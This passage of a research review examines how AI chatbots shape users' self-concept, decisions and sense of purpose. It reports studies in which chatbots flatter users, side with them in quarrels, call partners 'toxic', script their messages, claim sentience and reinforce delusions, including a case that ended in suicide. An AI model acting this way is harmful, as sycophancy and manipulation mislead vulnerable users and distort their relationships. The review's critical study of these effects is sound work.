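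The first experiment provides better evidence because the chatbot that was more like anxious participants was also less pleasant. One version of GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and the other a calm one. On average, people felt closer to the calm version. But the more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30), even though its messages were much gloomier. In the second experiment, more extroverted people felt closer to an extroverted chatbot, but introverts showed no preference for an introverted one.

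These conversations were short, and Castiello and colleagues measured closeness rather than change in self-concept. Their results still suggest a risk for anxious users. A chatbot that worries along with them may make them feel understood and strengthen their belief that they have a lot to worry about. Participants wrote more negative messages to the anxious version than to the calm one, and this difference was larger among the more anxious participants.

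Models also adapt to users without being told to. In Xing, Niu and Srivastava's *Chameleon LLMs* (2025), chatbots took personality tests before and after long conversations with simulated users. Their agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness shifted readily depending on the user's character, while their emotional stability and intellect changed less. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models strongly adapt their writing style to the conversation, some aspects more than others.

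In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed models to be cold or sarcastic, but over 100 turns the models drifted back towards their usual manner, and the cold ones became warmer and more humanlike. However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites research in which models moved away from their standard assistant personality during long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

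If a model keeps its usual manner, its users might all become a little more like the same cheerful assistant. But a model that adapts to its users may become gloomier with a gloomy user, who may then take its replies as confirmation of how they already see themselves. The self-concept experiment couldn't distinguish these effects, because Li and colleagues measured GPT-4o's traits separately from the conversations and didn't check whether it had become more like each participant.

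### What do users say they gain?

Regular users of AI companions often say that the chatbot helps them express who they already are. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used companions for four months to five years. One autistic participant said they could be fully themselves with AI, because people judged them for oversharing. Another found a chatbot "a more accurate mirror" because they held back less with it than with a therapist and could talk to it for hours.

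Being able to talk openly is a benefit for people who have learned to hide parts of themselves. The claim about accuracy is harder to accept, since the personality study with guided chats suggested that people may find a chatbot's profile of them accurate when it isn't. A sycophantic chatbot could seem accurate just because it agrees with what people already believe about themselves. Eom and Renner recruited only on Reddit forums about chatbots and AI companions, where people who value chatbots or companions are easier to find than people who tried one and gave up.

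Other people use chatbots to try out being someone else. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse 22,374 Reddit discussions about Character.AI. They describe users as both performers and directors, because people play a role in the story and also shape the character the chatbot plays. They call the platform a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people can experiment with social roles and emotions without involving anyone else. Users reported emotional outcomes that included attachment and embarrassment.

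A shy student could use such a sandbox to practise being the confident captain of a spaceship. If she then speaks up in a seminar and starts to think of herself as less shy, her self-concept has changed, probably for the better. But she may enjoy the game and stay as shy as before, just as actors don't usually become the characters they play. Ma and colleagues can't tell which is more common, because they studied what people posted rather than how they behaved. They also use "identity" interchangeably with "character" and "persona", so their findings mostly concern the roles people play, not people's lasting beliefs about themselves.

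According to self-expansion theory in psychology, a relationship can enlarge a person's sense of self. The theory is that people want to increase their abilities and broaden their outlook, and do so partly by treating a partner's resources and perspectives as their own. For example, a woman who marries a sailor may learn to sail and come to think of herself as an outdoor person.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) applied the theory to survey data from 467 American and British adults who used AI for social purposes. Participants showed how much they saw the AI as part of themselves by choosing one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. They also answered questions about how useful, enriching and close the relationship was, and whether they thought the AI could feel. A statistical method then sorted them into five groups, ranging from people who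 treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it.

People in the more intimate groups were much more likely to say the relationship met their need for closeness and belonging, but group membership was only weakly associated with loneliness. People could form a close bond with the AI without believing it had feelings. Practical use and companionship also tended to go together, so someone might use the same chatbot for help with a CV and for comfort after a job rejection.

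Sahandi and Banks interpret the five groups as stages of increasing self-expansion, but they surveyed each person only once. Someone who chooses heavily overlapping circles feels close to the AI. To show that the relationship expanded that person's sense of self, researchers would need to know what the person could do and how they described themselves before it began.

### "Is that really me?"

Some people who ask AI for help with personal conversations begin to doubt that their words and skills are their own. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle quarrels, dates and family problems. In close relationships, most preferred to take ideas from the chatbot and write their own messages, because its wording sounded artificial.

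A teacher whom the researchers call Coco said she sounded good at communicating when she used AI, but wondered, "is that really me?" She asked herself whether the skill would disappear if she stopped using AI and whether people would accept her without it. Another participant worried about losing their individuality because everyone else could get the same advice from the same chatbot.

Coco's doubt concerns her self-concept because it is about which abilities are hers. It may be justified. If she can comfort a friend only when a chatbot tells her what to say, she would be wrong to think of herself as good at comforting people. The doubt would be unfounded if she had learned the skill and could now use it without help.

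Some participants said this had happened to them. Jimmy, a car technician, said he had absorbed the chatbot's lessons and could now handle similar situations alone. Richard, a blind student, had been heartbroken when his parents wouldn't let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and thought they saw him as a burden. The chatbot suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in the crowd. He said this helped him talk to them and brought him closer to his family.

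Most participants described positive effects on themselves, and only a few reported self-doubt. People who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they no longer needed it. This suggests that successful advice doesn't always make people more dependent. But Wan and Hwang relied on participants' own accounts of how they had changed, and people who believe they have learned a skill may overestimate how well they would do without help.

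### Does any change last?

Researchers would have to measure self-concept repeatedly over months to find out whether talking with AI changes how people see themselves. Self-concept clarity is a natural measure, and it normally changes slowly. *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents* cites a pooled analysis of long-term studies in which people's earlier and later rankings on this measure correlated at 0.75, about as high as for personality traits. A lasting effect from a few minutes of conversation would therefore be surprising.

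The study that comes closest to testing this with a follow-up used pictures instead of conversation. In *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, Guan (2026) randomly assigned 328 Chinese adults to one of four tasks. Some wrote a short description of themselves, had ChatGPT turn it into an image and looked at the image for a minute. The table shows their average self-concept clarity on a seven-point scale.

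| Task | Before | Straight after |
|---|---|---|
| Described themselves and saw an AI image of the description | 4.65 | 4.84 |
| Described themselves, with no image | 4.66 | 4.73 |
| Described someone or something else and saw an AI image of it | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Looked at a ready-made AI image | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Two to three days later, people who had seen an image of themselves still scored about 0.23 points higher than the two groups that had seen other images, after adjusting for earlier scores and other differences. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is the opposite of the one predicted in the warning about AI.

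Part of the benefit may have come from writing the description, since people who wrote one without seeing an image also gained slightly. Guan didn't publicly register the analysis in advance. Usable follow-up data came from 95% of the people who saw their own image, compared with about 84% in the other two image groups, so people who got little from the exercise may have dropped out at different rates across these groups. A flattering image could also make someone more certain of a mistaken idea of themselves.

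Longer studies of chatbots have focused on outcomes other than self-concept clarity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked with Replika for 21 days with people who played word games. It measured self-esteem, which is how highly people think of themselves, but not self-concept clarity. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

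In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the chatbot came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. If self-concept works the same way, time spent with a chatbot may matter more than how much information it has about the user. This is a guess, because the study examined people's behaviour and attitudes towards AI, not their views of themselves.

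*Significant Other AI* (2025) argues that AI could support people's sense of identity, but says the evidence "remains limited". It proposes a study that would follow users for eight to 12 weeks with questionnaires, diaries and life-story interviews. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* argues that people may gradually work out who they are by describing themselves in different ways to a companion that doesn't judge them. Critics could use the proposed study design to test whether a companion that agrees with every description leaves people more confused about who they are.

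Such a study would need a comparison group, especially if it involved teenagers. Some studies have found that self-concept clarity rises during adolescence anyway, so without a comparison group, researchers could mistake normal development for an effect of the chatbot. The study would also have to account for the possibility that self-concept affects chatbot use. In *Short Video Addiction Risk Transitions Among University Students*, students with low addiction scores were more likely to stay low if they started with a clearer sense of who they were. Self-concept may affect the use of AI companions in the same way.

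## Do people let AI decide what they value and do?

A chatbot can take over some of people's decisions without changing their idea of who they are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Severe cases were rare, and people had usually asked for the judgments and instructions that put their independence at risk.

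Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, use the term "situational disempowerment" for the extent to which people's beliefs about a situation are false, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, such as loyalty, not passing preferences.

Suppose the lonely man asks his chatbot, which has heard only his side, whether his partner is manipulating him. If it says yes, he may believe something false about the relationship, which the study calls reality distortion. If it tells him that protecting himself matters more than talking things through, he may adopt a priority he doesn't really hold (value judgment distortion). If it writes an angry message and he sends it unchanged, he may act against what he cares about (action distortion).

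Each of these can happen without the others. The man could judge his partner fairly and want to reconcile, but still send a cold message because he was tired and the chatbot had already written it.

### How the study rated conversations

The study rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. In the man's case, the levels might look like this.

| Level | Reality | Value judgment | Action |
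|---|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot points out that it has heard only one side | It helps him work out what matters to him | He decides what to do and writes his own messages |
| Mild | It flatters him or lets a small error pass | He sometimes asks what it thinks is right, but makes up his own mind | He asks whether to send a message tonight |
| Moderate | It agrees that his partner is manipulative, on thin evidence | He regularly asks it who is in the wrong | He regularly asks what to do and lets it make some important decisions |
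| Severe | It confirms a delusion, such as a plot against him, or makes up evidence | He trusts only its moral guidance | He hands over decisions in many parts of his life |

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

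In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The initial filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe.

False alarms distort a count more when the thing being counted is rare. The study found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the software had wrongly given that rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,150 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

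### How often did it happen?

The table gives the rates for one week in December 2025. The mild and moderate figures come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
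| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, the most common subject. The potential for distortion was also greater when users were in distress, were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

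"Potential" means that a conversation could lead to distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could use that power to override the patient's wishes, but most doctors don't. In the Claude data, signs of actual distortion appeared in about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about one in 50 for action distortion.

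Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because their method depends on what users type in the same conversation. If the man regrets his message the next morning, he may tell his sister instead of the chatbot. But false alarms could make the rates too high. A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and the man might have written something worse on his own.

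Value judgments are especially hard to assess from conversations. A researcher can't tell that a judgment isn't someone's own without knowing what that person valued beforehand, and few people tell a chatbot that. People may also take years to notice that they have been living by someone else's priorities. Finding no cases in one week's conversations is therefore weak evidence that there were none. A separate sample of conversations that users had rated did contain some signs of value judgment distortion.

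### Verdicts, scripts and regret

Claude rarely invented facts in the conversations with potential for reality distortion. More often, it agreed too readily with what users already believed or confidently answered questions nobody could answer. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, though users' own identities and abilities also came up often. Many of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation, and in some severe cases users eventually made grandiose claims about themselves.

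Where value judgments were at stake, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, and users seldom disagreed.

In conversations with potential for action distortion, Claude most often wrote a complete script for the user. In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 or more times to ask for their next romantic message. Claude supplied the wording and emojis, told them to wait three or four hours before replying, and estimated their chances of success.

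Some users who had sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives immediately regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these are illustrative quotations from the software's summaries and may not be anyone's exact words. Their regret resembles the doubt of Coco, the teacher who asked "is that really me?" But these users had also damaged relationships or been rejected, and people often disown a message that went badly, even one they wrote themselves.

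Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret. Where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

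Training on such ratings could encourage these replies, just as it encourages flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not make such answers much more or less common.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different mix of people may have left ratings.

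Later data from Anthropic suggests that Claude flatters users more about relationships than about most subjects. According to *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked for advice on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a test on relationship advice.

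Most people don't hand over everything. Using data summaries that Anthropic (2026) shared with outside researchers, a Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (ones that affect others or are hard to undo) in over half of conversations. But in nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote.

### Does flattery change how people handle a quarrel?

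Transcripts can't establish how Claude's agreement affected users, but experiments can. The best-known ones are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which first compared 11 language models with people. Across several kinds of question, the models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, all by writers whom forum members had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

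Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had condemned and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

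An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the chatbot's instructions for the live conversations. One version of the chatbot had to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares their ratings after approving and disapproving replies, on seven-point scales.

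| Conflict | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real, discussed live | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, but it was still a full point on a seven-point scale, which is large for one conversation. The tone of the reply and whether people thought a human had written it made no detectable difference to these two outcomes. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

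Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain why participants felt less need to make amends.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Based on the reported percentages, people in the live experiment rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being right after the flattering chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. If they would have said 4.9 without talking to anyone, then flattery raised their rating by only 0.3 points and criticism lowered it by 0.7. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

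Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so the flattered participants weren't necessarily the ones who were mistaken. A chatbot instructed to condemn the others may have made some of them feel guilty about something that wasn't their fault. The experiment also measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

Another objection is that people flatter each other too, as Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University pointed out in a letter to *Science* (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be a neutral outsider, and that a different group of online workers gave similar results. They agreed that people close to the user might judge differently. A best friend, for example, might take the user's side as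 readily as a chatbot would.

### Experiments with a fairer comparison

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot. To produce its replies, they had a model write an ordinary reply and then remove any language that approved of the user. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with the flattering or the neutral version. The flattering group didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group did. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, though the two studies measured different outcomes.

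Flattery did have other effects over a longer period. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable things they had done or might do, such as refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

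However, they spent no less time with others, and the flattering chatbot didn't detectably make them less humble about their own opinions or lead them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. It did change where they wanted to go for advice, as personal conversations with ChatGPT had done in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of it to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chose, with or without talking to a chatbot first. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart.

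The chatbot flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for the option they were leaning towards than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't talked with it. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart.

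When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter people more, it no longer brought their choices detectably closer together, but it didn't drive them apart. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and arguments that come with it. The ordinary chatbot did less to bring choices together among people who rarely used AI, which fits this explanation.

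An investment decision differs from a quarrel in ways that could matter. The chatbot can supply useful facts about investing, but its only information about the man's partner is what he has typed. He also has more reason to want to be told that he is a good person than to be told to buy shares. None of these experiments measured how willing people were to make amends after a real quarrel they hadn't discussed with anyone, so the effect of flattery on that willingness remains uncertain.

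### Manipulation, deference or both?

Anthropic writes in its summary of the disempowerment study that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for Claude's judgments and accept them willingly. The company has an obvious interest in describing them that way, but the description fits many of the scripts. If the man asks for help with a message, then reads the chatbot's draft and sends it, he has deferred to the chatbot much as he might to a friend who is good with words. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself. It matters more whether the message expresses what he means.

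A person who asks for advice can still be manipulated. The man who asks whether his partner is manipulative wants an outside opinion. If the chatbot simply agrees with him, it exploits his tendency to favour evidence for what he already thinks and leaves him less able to judge. Such flattery, which he didn't agree to when he asked for advice, fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, even if nobody intended it.

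People also have trouble recognizing flattery. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and approval had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser more objective. Telling people about the flattery may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that an explicit warning made people trust a flattering chatbot less, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

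A man who lets a chatbot decide who is in the wrong is deferring to it, and he is also being manipulated if its answer is biased in his favour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who credited ChatGPT's validation with helping people through trauma or severe depression, and others who feared that it made people feel justified in cutting off friends and family. Someone who has been abused may need to hear that it wasn't their fault, and a chatbot that correctly tells them so has not manipulated them.

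Sharma and colleagues suggest that single instances of disempowerment could add up. If the man leaves his partner because of a chatbot's verdict, he may move to another city, make different friends and come to care about different things. He could make each of these later choices himself, but they would still follow from the chatbot's judgment. The researchers couldn't test this because they looked at each conversation separately and didn't know what users did afterward.

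## Can AI weaken a person's sense of purpose, or supply a false one?

Someone who rebuilds their life around a chatbot's judgment might end up with a weaker sense of purpose, or with aims they took from the chatbot. Researchers have rarely measured either outcome, and most studies of chatbot use focus on loneliness, mood or dependence. The few experiments on purpose or meaning in life lasted weeks at most, and they tested chatbots built to help people, not companions people chose for friendship or romance. The clearest evidence that chatbots can reinforce a new mission in life comes from people with delusions.

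### What happens when AI helps people think about their aims?

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which young Americans spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in a written journal. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), students received either the wellness app Flourish or a place on a waiting list. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* (Schöne, Salecha and colleagues) compares an ordinary chatbot with four that led people through set exercises, such as retelling their life as a hero's journey.

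| Experiment | People | Comparison | Effect on purpose or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | 224 | Written journal | Lower after talking with GPT-4o (β = −0.08) |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | Waiting list | An index that includes meaning held steady with the app and slipped without it (β = 0.04) |
| Schöne and colleagues | 2,922 | Ordinary chatbot | Higher in the short term after all four exercises |

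The effects in the first two trials are small. A β of −0.08 means a gap of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on how the statistical model coded the groups. The Flourish trial also can't separate the effect of the app's content from the effect of getting any attention at all. Three of its six researchers have ties to the company, including De Freitas, who advises it, holds shares in it and worked on the audit that found no manipulative farewells in Flourish. Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to all emotional support from AI.

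The career trial had the fairest comparison, because both groups answered much the same questions. People who talked with GPT-4o were afterward less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible, and a month later they had explored a wider range of careers, which may not be bad early in working life.

Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in all 17,930 turns of conversation from the trial's two studies. GPT-4o was instructed to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it praised them in half of its turns and hardly ever challenged them. The praise was not linked to any outcome, but pressure to decide was. The journal asked for each decision once, whereas GPT-4o asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up most doubtful. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but people who were already unsure would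 also have hesitated more and so been asked more often.

Other trials suggest AI is better at organising people's aims than at making those aims matter more to them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. Some had help from a chatbot, some filled in a reflective questionnaire, and some had no help. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were 3.45 with the chatbot, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with neither. Only the difference between the chatbot and no help was statistically significant.

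People felt more answerable to Leon than to a form, which may have kept them working. But their goals were no more "self-concordant", meaning people were no more likely to pursue them out of interest or conviction rather than pressure or guilt. Someone can progress faster towards a promotion without wanting it any more.

In a related experiment with 543 people, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) found that guidance and feedback from a chatbot led to more specific goals and better plans, but didn't make people more committed to the goals. Wen and Ma report a more hopeful result in a conference abstract, *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (2026). In their study of 111 participants, they report that an AI-guided exercise gave Chinese students a clearer view of their values and a stronger sense of authenticity.

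### How might a chatbot wear purpose away?

A chatbot could replace someone's aims with its own suggestions. The closest test is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), in which 200 adults advised people facing dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their values. Before advising on one dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-written reply. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns and away from social ones. The comparison group also received AI advice, so the difference came from the conversation.

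However, the shift was temporary, and a person can rank values differently for a few minutes without changing their sense of purpose. In the goal-setting experiment by Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, adding tailored suggestions to a chatbot's guidance made no detectable difference to the main measures of people's goals. Neither study followed people who asked the same chatbot for direction every week for a year.

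AI could also displace the effort and relationships that give many people their purpose. A father who finds purpose in helping his daughter with her homework may lose some of it if she asks a chatbot instead. *Reflective Agency* examined six journaling apps and users' responses to them, and concluded that people can lose agency when software does too much of their reflecting. The study didn't measure purpose before and after use, so its conclusion is a reason to run a trial that does.

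There is more evidence on relationships. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, found that people who were more engaged with chatbots at the end of the study spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gives an effect on well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation difference in chatbot engagement.

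Some users may have turned to chatbots because they had already lost touch with friends, which could explain even that small effect. The study can't rule this out because it recorded time with other people only in the second survey. Only 37% of the original participants returned for that survey, and its six questions on well-being didn't cover purpose. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers at the CESifo network tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier.

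Finally, a product could take up the time a person needs for other things. Sahandi and Banks surveyed 467 users, who spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their AI, or about 5% of their waking time. The standard deviation was 7.5 hours, so some people spent far longer. The average user might just watch less television, but someone who gives up a choir or a training course to spend 30 hours a week with an AI loses something harder to replace.

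### How a chatbot can reinforce a mission

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that a person doesn't give up despite contrary evidence. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which people may also hallucinate or have disorganised thoughts. Many delusions give the person a new identity or task, such as being a prophet, the discoverer of a law of physics or the only person who can prevent a disaster. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases involving chatbots, but it isn't a diagnosis.

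Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he may have found a flaw in the theory of relativity, and it replies that his idea could transform physics. Encouraged, he returns with a larger claim, and the chatbot praises that too. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) hypothesize in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that a "human-AI delusional feedback loop" of this kind explains the cases.

The loop raises the man's confidence because he treats praise as evidence. Suppose he starts out thinking his theory has a 1% chance of being right, and assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to praise a correct theory as a wrong one. Each round of praise then triples his odds, so five rounds raise them from 1:99 to 243:99, or a 71% chance. But if the chatbot praises nearly every theory, its praise is almost no evidence, and his estimate should stay near 1%.

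The loop also affects the model, which bases each reply partly on the conversation so far. If it has already called the theory a breakthrough ten times, it is more likely to do so again.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined this process in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. Some shared their own logs, and others' logs came through a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most exchanged with GPT-4o, and the researchers used another model to label them.

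The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one person that they had just described the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". It presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of messages. These figures are approximate, because a model labelled the messages and its labels matched those of human judges on about 78% of a test sample.

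Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from different religions. Another came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and felt obliged to kill its employees. That person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

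These people had taken on a new role or mission, and the chatbot had often encouraged it. The logs can't show how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs also can't show what these people would have come to believe without a chatbot.

### Do newer models still go along with delusions?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations to other models. The model being tested wrote its own reply to each user message, and another model judged whether that reply showed behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

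| Model | Replies showing delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original figure is high partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline for comparing newer models. GPT-5.4's rate was less than a third of that. But progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

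Results were worse in longer conversations. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points. With 350 more messages, the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Short tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for months.

A replay also doesn't show how the person would have responded. If GPT-5.4 had questioned the man's theory of relativity, he might have dropped it, argued back or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

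### Do chatbots start these episodes?

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient who already believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission" when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, after his treatment had started. The chatbot therefore can't have given him the mission, but it may have helped sustain his belief in it.

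*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and confusion and had been unable to sleep for a week, so doctors investigated possible physical causes.

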